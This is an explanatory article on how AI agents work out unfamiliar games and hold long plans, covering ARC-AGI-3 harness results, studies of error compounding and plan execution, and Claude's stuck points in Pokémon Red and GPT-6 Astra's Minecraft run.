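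In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues built a harness around this method. Their system, Schema, has the model decide which groups of cells are objects and which of their properties to track. The model then writes a program that takes the current state and an action and predicts the next state. The harness tests this program against everything that has happened so far. If a prediction is wrong, the model revises the program. Once the predictions match, the model uses the program to look for a plan.

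GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95% on the public games with Schema, compared with 13% in the official harness and 38% with OpenAI's memory settings. This suggests that a model already available in July could infer most of the rules if the software made it write them down and test them.

The 95% is generous, however, because whenever the model scored below 80 on a game, Zeng and colleagues ran that game again with more reasoning and kept the better result. They also used the public games, which anyone can study while designing a harness. The technical report illustrates why this matters with a harness that a team at Duke University built while working on three public games. In a variant of another game, the harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1%, but in a further game the model scored 0% with or without it.

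### Did the harness earn the score?

OpenAI's launch page for Astra presented the model's 99.9% score as reaching the benchmark's ceiling. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* objects that many reports then compared this score with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness, though TNW had printed the same comparison itself. The article also points out that Astra scored 34 points higher in the Provider Adapter with no reasoning than in the Standard harness with maximum reasoning.

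TNW is right about the comparison, but its headline goes too far. In the Standard harness, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra scored 62.7%, and no change of software explains that improvement. Sol also had retained reasoning and compaction in OpenAI's own test, where it scored 38.3% on the easier public games. Astra scored at least 96.7% on the harder semi-private games with much the same kind of memory. The memory made a large difference to both models, but it doesn't explain all of Astra's lead.

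What the harness supplied also matters. A pathfinder or a guidebook does part of the player's job, while the Provider Adapter only lets the model keep its earlier reasoning. OpenAI uses the same two features in ChatGPT and in Codex, its programming agent. ARC Prize now publishes both results because the Provider Adapter result is more useful for judging what Astra can do when given a task, while the Standard result is better for comparing models from different companies.

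One drawback of the Provider Adapter is that even ARC Prize can't see the saved reasoning, so nobody outside OpenAI can check exactly what Astra remembered. With the Standard harness, an outsider can read everything the model carried from one turn to the next.

Training is a more serious worry than the harness. The 55 games were new to Astra, but the format had been public for months, and a company could have trained its models on thousands of similar games. *ARC-AGI-3* describes signs of this with the two earlier ARC benchmarks. Gemini 3, for example, used the correct colours for the numbers in ARC puzzles although the prompt didn't mention the benchmark or say which number stood for which colour. There is no such evidence about Astra, and ARC Prize made the private games different from the public ones to guard against this kind of training. But a model trained on a thousand small grid games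 is still better prepared for the next one than a person who comes to a testing centre without that practice, even if the rules are new.

Specialised systems also do well on the benchmark. In ARC Prize's 2026 competition, entries ran for nine hours on a single graphics processor without internet access. Tufa Labs won an interim prize with a small open model that plays by writing and running Python. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Tufa Labs went on to win the ARC-AGI-3 track with 72.56%. Builders who prepare for this kind of game can evidently score well without one of the largest models, so a high score isn't proof of general ability.

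In November, GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to reach 100% on ARC-AGI-3, according to TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026). Faisal notes that it did so with the Provider Adapter.

### From small grids to large worlds

A language model can now work out the goal and rules of a game it has never seen. Astra did so in almost all of 55 private games, usually with fewer actions than a person. Practice on similar games may have helped, but Astra couldn't have been recalling a walkthrough, because none existed for these games.

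These games have deterministic rules and closed-ended goals, though, as ARC Prize itself points out. In a deterministic game, the same action in the same situation always has the same result, so one careful test can establish a rule. A noisy environment requires more tests. If an action works 70% of the time, an agent would need nearly 50 tries to have a good chance of showing, by the usual statistical standards, that it works more than half the time. An agent that drew its conclusion from one or two tries, as Astra often could in these games, would be wrong much of the time.

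The games also help the player find the goal. The first level is easy enough to serve as a tutorial, and the software reports which level the agent has reached. An increase in that number shows that the agent's last few moves achieved something. Later levels build on the same rules. In a large role-playing game, by contrast, a player can spend hours going the wrong way before anything reveals the mistake.

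The games also don't test how models handle large worlds or time pressure. Most take a person only a few minutes, and the grid doesn't change while the model thinks. Astra won NetHack, which has a much larger world and a great deal of chance, but the agent had the source code and so knew the rules. In these results, it has coped with unknown rules only in small worlds.

Pokémon Brown, a fan-made game, comes closer to the important case, a game that is both large and unfamiliar. It is full-sized, and far fewer people have written about it than about Pokémon Red. Its basic rules are the same as Red's, however, so an agent has less to discover than in ARC-AGI-3. One system in *GameBoyWorlds* never left Brown's first town. That single failure is weak evidence about the strongest models, but it is a reason not to assume that an agent that can work out a small grid game will also find its way through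 a large, unfamiliar world.

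## Whether models can hold a plan over thousands of steps

The Minecraft team's route from stone tools to the End was far longer than any ARC-AGI-3 game. A model that can understand an unfamiliar game may still be unable to follow a plan for thousands of steps without losing track of where it is.

Agents have finished very long games, yet researchers have watched models go wrong within 15 turns on a trivial task. Much of this apparent contradiction comes from testing different parts of planning on very different models.

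### Four jobs that people call planning

An agent that wants to get past the thirsty guard in Pokémon Red has four jobs:

- **Breaking the goal into subgoals.** It needs a drink, money to pay for it and a shop that sells drinks.
- **Ordering the subgoals.** It has to earn the money before it goes to the shop, and visit the shop before it goes to the gate.
- **Keeping track of the state.** It has to know where it is, how much money it has and whether it has already bought the drink.
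- **Carrying out what it decided.** It has to walk to the shop, pick the right item from the menu and walk back.

An agent that fails at any of these jobs ends up at the gate without a drink, so we can't tell from the outcome alone what went wrong. A list of subgoals would help an agent that didn't know the guard was thirsty, but not one that chose the wrong item in the shop.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that researchers have often blamed poor reasoning for failures of execution. If a model follows the correct procedure for many steps and then makes a mistake, it evidently had the right procedure but failed to execute it.

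### How small errors add up

Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of making an error at each step and can't recover from any error. Its chance of completing 2,000 steps is 0.99 to the power 2,000, or about two in a billion.

Real agents repair many of their errors, and this changes the result enormously. Let q be the chance of an error on any one step, r the chance that the agent repairs an error before it ruins the run, and n the number of steps. The chance of an unrepaired error on each step is q(1 − r), so the chance of finishing is

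(1 − q(1 − r))^n.

With an error rate of 1% and 2,000 steps, the formula gives these results.

| Share of errors repaired | Chance of finishing |
|---|---|
| None | About 2 in a billion |
| 50% | About 1 in 23,000 |
| 90% | 14% |
| 95% | 37% |
| 99% | 82% |

The Minecraft run shows how much depends on repairs, since 22% of the agents' 2,783 programs ended in an error. If each program counts as one step, the agents needed to repair all but about one error in 900 to have an even chance of getting through them all. This didn't take exceptional skill, because a failed program in Minecraft often only wastes time. r therefore depends on the environment as well as the agent.

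NetHack is much less forgiving. GPT-6 Astra's win took 37,140 turns. To have a one-in-three chance of surviving that long, an agent can make a fatal mistake only about once every 34,000 turns on average. An agent that lost track of its plan every few hundred turns would be very unlikely to win.

Sinha and colleagues calculate that an agent unable to correct its errors can finish a task of at most ln(s)/ln(p) steps with probability s, where p is its accuracy per step. Such an agent has an even chance of completing 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 693 steps at 99.9%. A gain in accuracy that hardly shows on a test of short questions can therefore make the longest task it can finish at the same odds ten times longer.

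### Where the formula goes wrong

The formula assumes that q and r stay the same throughout a run and that an error on one step doesn't change the chance of an error on the next, but neither is true of real agents. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, cites evidence that failures cluster at a particular stage of a run and that coding agents show measurable signs of strain before they fail.

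If errors aren't independent, the true chance of success can be higher or lower than the formula suggests. Suppose half of all runs have no unrepaired errors, while the other half average one per thousand steps. The overall average is one per two thousand steps, for which the formula predicts 37% success over 2,000 steps. The true figure is 57%, because all the errors occur in half of the runs. If errors instead make further errors more likely, an agent will do worse than its early accuracy suggests.

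Repairing errors also adds steps, so *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) separates the number of steps a task requires from the number an agent takes. Repeated failures can turn a job of 20 operations into one of 80. By the formula, an agent that repairs 95% of its errors has a 37% chance of finishing if it needs 2,000 steps, but a 14% chance if it needs 4,000.

Steps also differ in importance. In one run from the same paper, the agent took 98 actions, but only two changed anything outside the agent, one by renaming an account and the other by sending a message to the wrong person. An error rate averaged over all 98 actions is a poor measure of how well such a run went.

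### Following a plan when there is nothing to decide

Sinha and colleagues tested execution by removing the other three jobs as far as they could. They gave each model a dictionary that paired five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. On each turn they named a word, and the model had to look up its number, add it to a running total and report the new total. If the first two words were "apple" (12) and "river" (−30), the correct totals were 12 and −18.

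They ran this test on Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) and Gemma 3 models with 4 to 27 billion, and told them to answer without reasoning first. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first step. But within 15 turns, the chance that even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had made no mistakes fell below 50%. A model with a steady accuracy of 99% would have taken 69 turns to fall that far.

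The models' accuracy fell as they went on, and Sinha and colleagues edited the record of earlier turns to find out why. When they replaced every past answer with a correct one, accuracy at turn 100 was still below its starting level, so the length of the text caused some of the decline. When they planted wrong answers instead, accuracy was lower still, and it kept falling as they planted more. Larger models were no less affected by the wrong answers. The researchers suspect that this effect comes from training, which teaches a model to continue a text in the same pattern.

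Models that reason before they answer did not have this problem and could carry out far more steps in a single reply. DeepSeek-V3, without reasoning, failed at four steps. Its reasoning counterpart, R1, managed more than 100, Claude 4 Sonnet managed 432, and GPT-5 managed more than 2,100.

The leading agents of 2026 generally reason before they act, so the spiral of errors mainly affects older models and cheap ones with reasoning switched off. But GPT-5's 2,100 steps are not equivalent to 2,100 turns of a game, because the model was given the complete plan and every number, and its environment did not change.

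### Agents that don't follow their own plans

An agent given only a goal has to write a plan and then follow it. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) had three models (Qwen3.6-35B, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Gemma-4-26B) write a plan for each task. They then put the plan in the prompt and let the model choose one action at a time in the usual loop. The tasks came from ALFWorld (household chores described in text), Mind2Web and WebArena (using websites) and SWE-bench Verified (fixing software bugs).

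A program compared each plan with what the agent did. A run passed if the agent carried out all the steps the program could check, in the planned order, even if it did other things in between. These are the pass rates for Qwen3.6-35B, in per cent, by number of steps in the plan.

| Tasks | Under 4 | 4–5 | 6–7 | 8–10 | Over 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 67 | 37 | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| Mind2Web | 62 | 32 | 18 | 9 | 4 |
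| SWE-bench Verified | 48 | 22 | 14 | 6 | 4 |
| WebArena | 66 | 59 | 40 | 18 | 5 |

These figures are alarming for plans thousands of steps long, but part of the decline comes from errors compounding. An agent with an 80% chance of matching each step will match all of a five-step plan 33% of the time and all of a ten-step plan 11% of the time. The checking program is also rough. It agreed with human judges only slightly more than chance would predict (kappas of 0.31 and 0.34, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), though the two judges agreed with each other about as poorly.

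Departing from a plan can also be sensible. An agent looking for an apple might plan to search the cupboard and then the fridge, but it should skip the fridge if it finds the apple in the cupboard. Oota and colleagues had another model rate the plans on ALFWorld and found that the ratings had almost no relation to whether the agent succeeded.

Writing a plan hardly helped. On ALFWorld, DeepSeek-V4-Flash succeeded in 44% of tasks without a plan and 48% with one in its prompt. On SWE-bench Verified, its success rate fell from 38% to 36% when it had a plan.

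Plans helped much more when software made the agent follow them. In the "hierarchical" version, one call to the model divides the task into subgoals and hands each to a separate worker call. This raised DeepSeek's success rate to 84% on ALFWorld and 44% on SWE-bench Verified. A "search" version reached 92% on ALFWorld, but it had extra attempts, because it carried out several plans and kept the run that a judge rated highest. Search still led by at least 12 percentage points on ALFWorld when the same judge chose among three ordinary attempts.

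The researchers picked these best versions after seeing the results. When DeepSeek had to choose how to plan for itself, it reached 72% on ALFWorld, up from 48%. But none of the three models chose a method for individual tasks any better than its general habits would predict. All three are small or inexpensive by late-2026 standards, and nobody has published the same test on GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.

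### Which skill runs out first

In a separate study, *LUMINA*, Rakhsha, Hehn and colleagues (2026) tried to find out which part of planning holds agents back. They gave agents perfect help with one skill at a time and measured the improvement. For planning, they gave the agent an instruction for the current turn. For tracking state, they gave it an exact description of the current state. A third kind of help deleted the old history once the state help had supplied a summary.

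They built three small worlds in which a program can always work out the best move.

In ListWorld, the agent removes unwanted items from a list, working from left to right. Each removal shifts the later items one position to the left. To remove 7 and 9 from the list 4, 7, 2, 9, the agent first removes the item in position 2, which moves the 9 from position 4 to position 3. An agent that still goes by the original list will make a mistake. Deleting the history helped most here, probably because it left only the current list.

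In TreeWorld, the agent searches a branching structure for a hidden value and has to remember which branches it hasn't opened. The state helper was most useful there. In GridWorld, the agent crosses a grid with holes in it. The planning helper improved its results, the state helper made little difference, and deleting the history made the results worse.

The results also varied with model size. Deleting the history helped Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters but hurt those with 14 and 32 billion. Anthropic's context resets likewise stopped being useful once a better model arrived. Removing context to make up for a small model's weakness can deprive a larger model of information it could use.

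At least in these models, then, planning failures come from more than one weakness. Rakhsha and colleagues also found cases in which more than 60% of an agent's moves were optimal but it almost never completed the task. The gap between move accuracy and task completion was particularly wide in ListWorld, where one wrong removal makes the task impossible to complete. The study used Qwen3, Gemma 3 and GPT-4o without the extended reasoning that current agents use, so its percentages are a poor guide to the strongest models. Its method would still be a good way to find out where those models fail.

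Outside games, the state of a task includes what the user asked for, what the agent has already done, what it has produced and what it has discovered. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) attributes much of the difficulty of long jobs to agents that fail to keep their record of this state up to date. It proposes dividing the work into stages and independently checking the record after each one. Without these checks, an agent that wrongly records part of the work as finished will base the rest of its plan on that mistake.

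### Agents that walked past the keys

In one study, agents appear to have failed at the most basic part of planning, identifying the subgoals. Jiwatode, Fuchs and colleagues (2026), in *Spatial Reasoning in LLM Game Agents*, built three maze games in the framework that Togelius's group had used. The first game is a plain maze, the second has a locked exit that needs a key, and the third has two coloured keys, two matching doors and a goal tile. In the third game, agents often went straight to the goal and ignored the keys and doors.

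The agents in that game gave up points, but they may still have understood how to win. A player gets one point for each key, one for each door and three for the goal, so an agent that collects everything scores seven and one that goes straight to the goal scores three. Reaching the goal counts as a win either way.

The locked exit is better evidence, because an agent can't leave without the key. Agents won 24% of those games and 33% of the plain mazes. The one extra subgoal seems to have lowered their win rate, though the study doesn't separate forgetting the key from getting lost on the way to it.

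All the models were small, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, and the smallest hardly ever won. Reasoning before each answer raised the overall win rate from 8% to 43%. Planning further ahead also helped. Agents that chose one move at a time won 18% of games, while those that committed to ten won 31% and spent less time on each move.

The prompt contained the current grid but no record of earlier moves, so an agent choosing single moves had to find its route again every turn. An agent that planned ten moves at a time had to do this far less often. It could safely follow all ten without rechecking the grid because the mazes had no moving enemies.

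### Subgoals as a checklist

People who build agents have tried to keep them on plan by having them write down subgoals and check them off. In *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Gooding and colleagues (2026) did this with Gemini 2.5 Pro on 165 website tasks. The model listed its subgoals at the start. Before each action, it reviewed what it had done, marked the subgoals it had completed and used the remaining ones to choose its next move.

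The success rate rose from 23.0% to 32.1%, which meant the model completed about 15 more tasks. On GitLab, a site for managing code, the rate rose from 30% to 50%, but on Reddit the model completed one fewer task.

The list of subgoals was more useful for measuring progress than for directing the agent. A successful run had usually completed a larger share of its subgoals than a failed one. But about 40% of successful runs left at least one subgoal undone, because the agent had found another way. A harness that required every subgoal would have hindered those runs.

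Wang and colleagues also used subgoals to train a model. In ordinary reinforcement learning for such tasks, the model gets a reward only if it finishes, so a long attempt that fails near the end earns as little as one that fails immediately. The researchers trained a second model to estimate progress, P, on a scale from 0 to 1, and changed the reward for each step from r to

r + α(P_after − P_before),

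where r is now the ordinary reward, and α sets how much progress counts. In a task with three subgoals, completing one of them raises P by about a third, so the model learns something from partial success.

Gemma 3, with 12 billion parameters, reached 43.0% after this training and 35.1% with a similar method that lacked the progress reward, so the subgoals added about eight points. The paper's headline comparison, with 6.4% for the untrained model, exaggerates the effect of the subgoals because it includes the effect of other training.

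### Looking around before starting

An agent may plan badly because it doesn't yet know its environment. In *MAP*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) had agents explore before they attempted the task. The agents first learned the general rules of an environment from practice tasks, then explored the particular one they faced and recorded where things were and what each object could do. Exploration counted towards the same step limit as the other agents had.

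On ALFWorld, GPT-4o-mini's success rate rose from 21.9% to 46.2%. It reached only 31.0% when it drew up its map while working on the task, so exploring first evidently helped. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a much stronger model, had little room to improve and went from 96.6% to 99.6%. Strong models can still benefit if the task is hard enough. On ScienceWorld, a harder set of text-based science tasks, DeepSeek-V4-Pro rose from 32.3% to 41.2%.

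Liu and colleagues also tried the method with Claude Opus 4.6 on the 25 public ARC-AGI-3 games. It improved results in 22 of them, though scores stayed low. In the maze game tu93, the model completed four levels instead of none but scored only 3.34%.

They conclude that a more capable model would run into the same trouble unless it explored first. GPT-6 Astra's results a few months later count against this, because Astra worked out the rules and wrote them down even though its harness had no separate mapping stage. The exploration still mattered, but nobody had to build it into the harness.

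### Planning an empire

Breaking a goal down is harder when the subgoals compete for the same resources. In the strategy game Civilization, a player founds cities, researches technology, negotiates with rivals and fights wars, and every soldier a city trains delays a library or a granary. *SAGA* (Jin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether better-organised information would help a model plan in a free game of this kind.

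They made three changes. Their software turned map coordinates into sentences about what was near each city or unit, in which direction it lay and how threatening it was. The planning model got a short summary of the empire and could request details, instead of receiving everything at once. It also issued separate instructions for areas such as city building and the army. Every six turns, the system reviewed its progress and set new short-term goals, such as producing three settlers and two granaries within ten turns.

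All the systems used the same model, Doubao-Seed-1.8, and played ten games of 150 turns each. SAGA's average score was 60.7, against 47.8 for the best of five rival systems. Scores varied so much between games that this lead could be chance (p = 0.06). SAGA had a clearer lead in buildings, averaging 16.3 against 7.5 for the next best system. Buildings take a long time to bring benefits, so their number is a fair sign of whether an agent can stick to a long-term plan while enemies approach.

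Jin and colleagues then removed one part of SAGA at a time. The score fell by 25% without the descriptions of the map and by 49% without the ability to request details. Removing the six-turn reviews lowered the score by 26% and technology by 56%, because the planner abandoned research partway through and switched cities to new projects before they had finished the old ones. The model could still react to threats without the reviews, and its army was slightly larger than with them.

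These results support the view that the harness matters, but they don't show that the model could have planned this well on its own. Experts wrote instructions for every role in the system, including advice on what to pay attention to and what makes a good subgoal. The researchers consider this advice necessary. The games also stopped after 150 turns, so they tested planning only through the opening and middle of a game.

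### Long plans in the newest models

Most of the failures above come from models that were small, old or not reasoning before they answered. We can't assume the strongest models share these weaknesses to the same degree, especially after the wins in Minecraft and NetHack. But some of the newest models still do worse on longer tasks.

*ExeWorldBench* (2026) tests whether models can write code for three-dimensional scenes in which one event physically causes the next, as in a chain of falling dominoes. Claude Fable 5.1, working in Claude Code, and GPT-6 Astra on its own both scored about a fifth as high on 13-stage chains as on short ones. Astra's score fell much less when it worked in OpenAI's Codex. Building a long mechanism is a different task from playing a long game, so these results don't contradict the wins. But they show that the newest models can lose track of a plan well before a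 thousand steps, and that the harness still affects how soon this happens.

Agents have particular trouble with steps that nothing reminds them to take. In *ASIWorld* (2026), a survival game, most agents eventually recovered from errors the game reported, often after much trial and error. They were worse at preparing for later needs and at remembering small details from instructions they had read early on. Ten of the agents completed every stage of growing food, but none cooked more than one basic kind of meal. Agents kept going more reliably when the game displayed a count of their progress, and they tended to forget the final steps, which had no counter.

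A single repair rate hides the difference between errors an agent can see and errors it can't. Suppose an agent makes errors on 1% of its steps, sees all of them and repairs 95%. Its chance of finishing 2,000 steps without an unrepaired error is 37%. If one error in ten instead produces no warning and is never repaired, and the agent still repairs 95% of the rest, that chance falls to about 5%.

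## What happens when an agent gets stuck

An agent that doesn't notice its mistake can stay stuck for days. The longest public record of this is Claude's attempts at Pokémon Red, which Anthropic's David Hershey began streaming in early 2025. One Claude model after another got stuck, sometimes for months, until Claude Opus 4.7 finished the game in May 2026.

### From Mt. Moon to Victory Road

On its second attempt at Pokémon, Claude 3.7 Sonnet needed 78 hours to get out of Mt. Moon, a fairly simple cave near the start of the game, according to the 2025 forum post *So how well is Claude playing Pokémon?* The post gives 26 hours as the average human time for the whole game. It also estimates that Claude took about 10,000 actions in 40 hours. At that rate, Mt. Moon would have taken around 19,500 actions. The attempt ended at 35,000 actions with two badges.

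The next four models (Claude Sonnet 4, Opus 4, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5) reached the hard parts faster but made no real progress beyond them. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, got through Mt. Moon in about 1,000 steps and went on to places no Claude model had reached, where it got stuck.

| Model | Where it got stuck | For how long | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Mt. Moon, a cave | 78 hours | It found the exit |
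| Claude Opus 4.5 | Outside the gym of Erika, the fourth leader | About 8,000 steps | It left and came back later |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Team Rocket Hideout, a maze | About 9,000 steps at one spot | It took the only open path |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Silph Co., an office building | Just over 50,000 steps | It picked up a key from the floor |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Cinnabar Mansion, a house of switches and barriers | 112,000 steps | It found another key |
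| Claude Opus 4.6 | Victory Road, the last cave | Months | Opus 4.7 took over |

Opus 4.5 spent about 70% of its first 230,000 steps in two buildings, Silph Co. and the Cinnabar Mansion. Most of the other obstacles took it a few thousand steps or fewer. The time needed to finish a long delegated task may therefore depend much more on the one or two places where the agent gets stuck than on how fast it usually works.

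Opus 4.5 was still in Victory Road when its successor came out and the stream restarted the game. Opus 4.6 reached the same cave in about 30,000 steps, then stayed there for months. Opus 4.7 got through, lost a close match against the champion, bought healing items and won.

### Why the step counts are hard to compare

A step on the stream is one round of reasoning followed by some input to the game. Opus 4.7 could send longer sequences of button presses in a step than earlier models, and could press A several times to get through menus and conversations. So even where it took fewer steps than Opus 4.6 to reach the same point, it might have needed more presses.

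Hershey also gave Opus 4.7 tools for zooming in on part of the screen and for saving screenshots to look at later. Before Opus 4.5 played, he had changed how the harness labelled the sliding floor tiles in the Team Rocket Hideout, and made it wait until the character stopped spinning before taking a screenshot. Those two changes made the hideout somewhat easier.

Other changes made the game harder. Hershey removed a critic, hints about the graphics and more general advice that earlier harnesses had included. Nobody has published full runs of the older models in the newest harness, so it is uncertain how much of the improvement came from the models. But a few extra button presses can't explain the drop from about 19,500 actions in Mt. Moon to about 1,000, particularly since Opus 4.5 did not have the longer sequences.

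Luck also helped Opus 4.7. A Pokémon that knows the move Dig can take the player straight out of a cave, and earlier Claude models had used it when they were stuck on a puzzle, which reset the puzzle and erased their progress. When Opus 4.7 got the item that teaches Dig, it happened to have no Pokémon that could learn the move, and it later threw the item away to make space.

### What kept Claude from moving on

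Viewers could read Claude's written reasoning as it played, so they often had a good idea of what had gone wrong. Their explanations are less reliable than experiments, because each describes a single run and most of the long delays probably had several causes.

The most straightforward problem an agent can have is being unable to see what it needs. Opus 4.5 couldn't see the floor switches in Victory Road, so it had to push the boulders blindly. Better vision fixed this for Opus 4.7, which could see the switches even without zooming in.

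Better vision would have helped less in Silph Co., because the harness already marked the card key on the floor with a small text label. Opus 4.5 often failed to notice the label, and it treated things on the ground as worthless anyway. When it noticed the key, it often mistook it for an irrelevant character. It checked the floors repeatedly for weeks, then picked up the key on one trip for no obvious reason.

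Viewers disagree about which of these two problems Opus 4.6 had in Victory Road. Some say it couldn't see the switches. Others say it noticed that one tile looked different, considered whether it was a switch, and decided it was floor decoration. If the second group is right, the main failure was in reasoning, because the only walkable tile that looks different from the others is an obvious place to try a boulder.

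In the Cinnabar Mansion, Claude Opus 4.5 had to work out which switches moved which barriers. It kept getting this wrong and writing the wrong answers in its notes. A model that reads such a note hours later has no record of how weak the evidence was, so it may plan around a barrier that is no longer there. But when Opus 4.5 wrote down a route that worked, it could usually follow it again.

Losing notes can be as harmful as writing false ones. On its third attempt at the game, Claude 3.7 Sonnet lost a battle in Mt. Moon, and the game sent it back to the last Pokémon Centre it had visited, outside the cave. It thought it had got through the cave, so it deleted its notes on the route. Opus 4.6 wrote down what a floor switch looked like, and the description helped it with later puzzles until it deleted the note while tidying its files.

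Expecting the answer in one place made Claude worse at recognising what was around it. In the Team Rocket Hideout, Opus 4.5 was looking for an elevator to the right, but the only way forward was to the left, over floor arrows that slide the player along. It visited that spot dozens of times and seemed to detect the arrows on fewer than five visits, although it could usually recognise them elsewhere. It also mistook a grey wall for the elevator.

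Finally, Claude sometimes repeated what had already failed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's second attempt ended because it never worked out that it had to talk to a character called Bill. It walked in circles, re-entered the same buildings and complained that the game might be broken. Opus 4.5 spent about four days walking around Erika's gym and trying to use the move Cut on its roof. It knew that Cut had something to do with getting in, but it needed to use the move on a nearby tree.

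### Stuck, or just slow?

By definition, an agent is stuck only if some available action would bring progress. The agent usually can't check this, because if it knew of such an action it would take it. An agent that has searched five floors of Silph Co. without finding the key may be about to find it on the sixth, or may have walked past it on the second.

A simple calculation shows how much evidence it might need. Suppose an agent's method either has a 5% chance of success on each try or can't work at all, and the agent begins by thinking these equally likely. After n failures, the probability that the method can't work is

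1 / (1 + 0.95^n).

Suppose there is a 50% chance that a method can work, and that if it can, each attempt has a 5% chance of success. After 10 failures, the probability that the method can't work is 63%, and it takes 43 failures to reach 90%. If a working method would instead succeed half the time, the probability reaches 94% after four failures. An agent should therefore recognise very quickly that it can't walk through a wall, but it could reasonably search a large building many times for something that is easy to miss.

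In practice an agent doesn't know the odds, and often doesn't know how many times it has tried. Once the harness has compacted the early attempts, a note such as "searched floor 5, nothing there" could refer to one search or twelve. Opus 4.5 was better than earlier models at noticing repeated events, but only while those events were still in its context window.

Deciding what counts as the same attempt is also hard. Opus 4.5 stood on many squares around Erika's gym, and each could look like a new test, but all of them tested the idea that there was a gap in the wall. Counting failed button presses would not have revealed this, but listing the ideas it had tried would have, because the list would have been very short.

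Some randomness can break an agent out of a loop, but it doesn't solve a puzzle. The 2025 forum post originally suggested that random button presses could finish Pokémon, but it was corrected after readers pointed out that the supposedly random runs had involved human direction. If a boulder puzzle needs one particular sequence of 20 moves, each in one of four directions, a random sequence has about one chance in a trillion of being right.

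### Knowing when to leave

When Opus 4.7 wasn't making progress, it tended to try something else sooner. This helped it inside puzzles, but helped less when it left the puzzle altogether.

Leaving a problem and returning later sometimes worked. In Silph Co., Opus 4.7 mistook a locked door for a conveyor belt and couldn't work out where to use its card key, so it went off to do something else and solved the problem when it came back. Opus 4.5 also gave up on Erika's gym, spent more than 13,000 steps on the Team Rocket Hideout and other tasks, and found the tree almost immediately when it returned. A second visit lets a model look at the scene again without a long record of its failed idea in the context window.

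But Opus 4.7 also left places where it only needed more time. When it had trouble in a dark cave called Rock Tunnel, it went to get Flash, a move that lights up the cave for human players. The harness already marked the squares Claude could walk on, so the trip didn't help. Claude also switched back and forth between dungeons it could have finished one at a time, which added a journey with each switch.

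Repeated switching wastes steps even if the agent loses no work. Suppose two puzzles take 500 steps each and the walk between them takes 200. An agent that finishes the first before starting the second needs 1,200 steps. If it changes puzzle after every 250 steps, it makes the walk three times and needs 1,600. If leaving also resets the puzzle, as can happen with boulders, an agent on this schedule never finishes either one.

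Persisting with a wrong idea can be a far worse mistake than leaving a puzzle too early. An agent that keeps circling a building with the wrong idea of how to enter may never get in, however many steps it has. Changing tactics within a puzzle is therefore a better first response than leaving it, because the agent can test a new idea without losing its position. It can still leave later if several different ideas fail.

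Opus 4.7 was also sometimes slow to change its approach. In one Victory Road puzzle, its notes and saved screenshots showed a switch to the left, but the model took nearly a day to work out that it should keep pushing the boulder left. At least one regular viewer found it slightly more stubborn than Opus 4.6. One long run per model is not enough to tell whether persistence is a stable trait of each model or depends mostly on the puzzle.

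Opus 4.5 kept trying long after most people would have stopped playing, and this got it past several obstacles that viewers thought would end its run. Viewers repeatedly called for Hershey to step in before the model found the answer, sometimes by accident. Such persistence is an advantage in a game that can't be permanently lost, provided somebody is willing to pay for the steps.

### The explosion and the potatoes

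An agent can also get stuck after a setback. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra was making progress in a 141-hour Minecraft run for Vals AI until a creeper blew up its bed and the chest holding its blaze rods and ender pearls. Astra then spent hours farming potatoes.

People observed Astra lose its equipment, find out some time later, and then repeat a farming task for hours without getting any closer to the dragon. Tom's Hardware describes the agent as sad and defeated and calls the farming a human lapse in motivation, but several ordinary explanations fit this behavior without requiring an emotion.

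The agent may have started planting potatoes for food. A Minecraft character needs to eat, so this is a sensible way to begin again after a serious loss. The agent may then have carried on because its plan didn't specify how many potatoes were enough, or because the larger plan had dropped out of its context and only the farming task was left. Farming also produces regular small successes, since each harvest adds potatoes, and an agent that judges itself by those would have no reason to think that anything was wrong. A video of the character planting potatoes can't show which explanation is right, but the agent's notes and reasoning from those hours might.

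Tom's Hardware exaggerates when it says that the explosion effectively reset Astra's progress to zero. Astra's farm for blaze rods was in the Nether, where blazes live and creepers don't, so an explosion at the camp could not have damaged it. If Astra had recorded the way back, it could have replaced the six rods faster than it first collected them. Losing the bed made this harder, because the character would no longer reappear at the camp after its next death.

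By the definition used so far, Astra was probably stuck for at least part of those hours, because it had an obvious step available: replacing its equipment and returning to the Nether. It got further than any other system in Vals AI's test, so it was not a weak player in general.

The Gemini team that killed the dragon recovered from far more setbacks, including 605 deaths, partly because its four agents could retrieve each other's belongings. But they also kept 15 ender pearls in a single shared chest. Faldor and colleagues report no explosion that destroyed the chest, but if a creeper had reached it, the run might have taken much longer. If Astra had divided its valuables between two chests some distance apart, one explosion would not have destroyed nearly everything.

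### Ways to get an agent moving again

A critic is the most common remedy in Pokémon harnesses. It can detect that the agent has tried to walk through the same wall for an hour, which the agent may miss while reasoning about its next step. But a critic that reads only the agent's notes will miss any false claim they contain. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's harness had a critic that helped maintain its notes, and the model still deleted its route through Mt. Moon. To catch that mistake, the critic would have needed to compare the claim "I got through" with the name of the town where the character was standing.

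The record on Pokémon Red doesn't show how much critics help. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a critic and still got badly stuck, while Opus 4.7 won without one, but Opus 4.7 was also a much better model.

A progress counter is a simpler option. The livestream displayed a timer showing how long Claude had been in Mt. Moon, and a harness can show the agent a similar count. Ordinary software keeps the count, so compaction doesn't erase it. The agent still has to work out what to do next, but "60 hours in this cave, no new rooms for the last 40" is strong evidence that its current idea is wrong.

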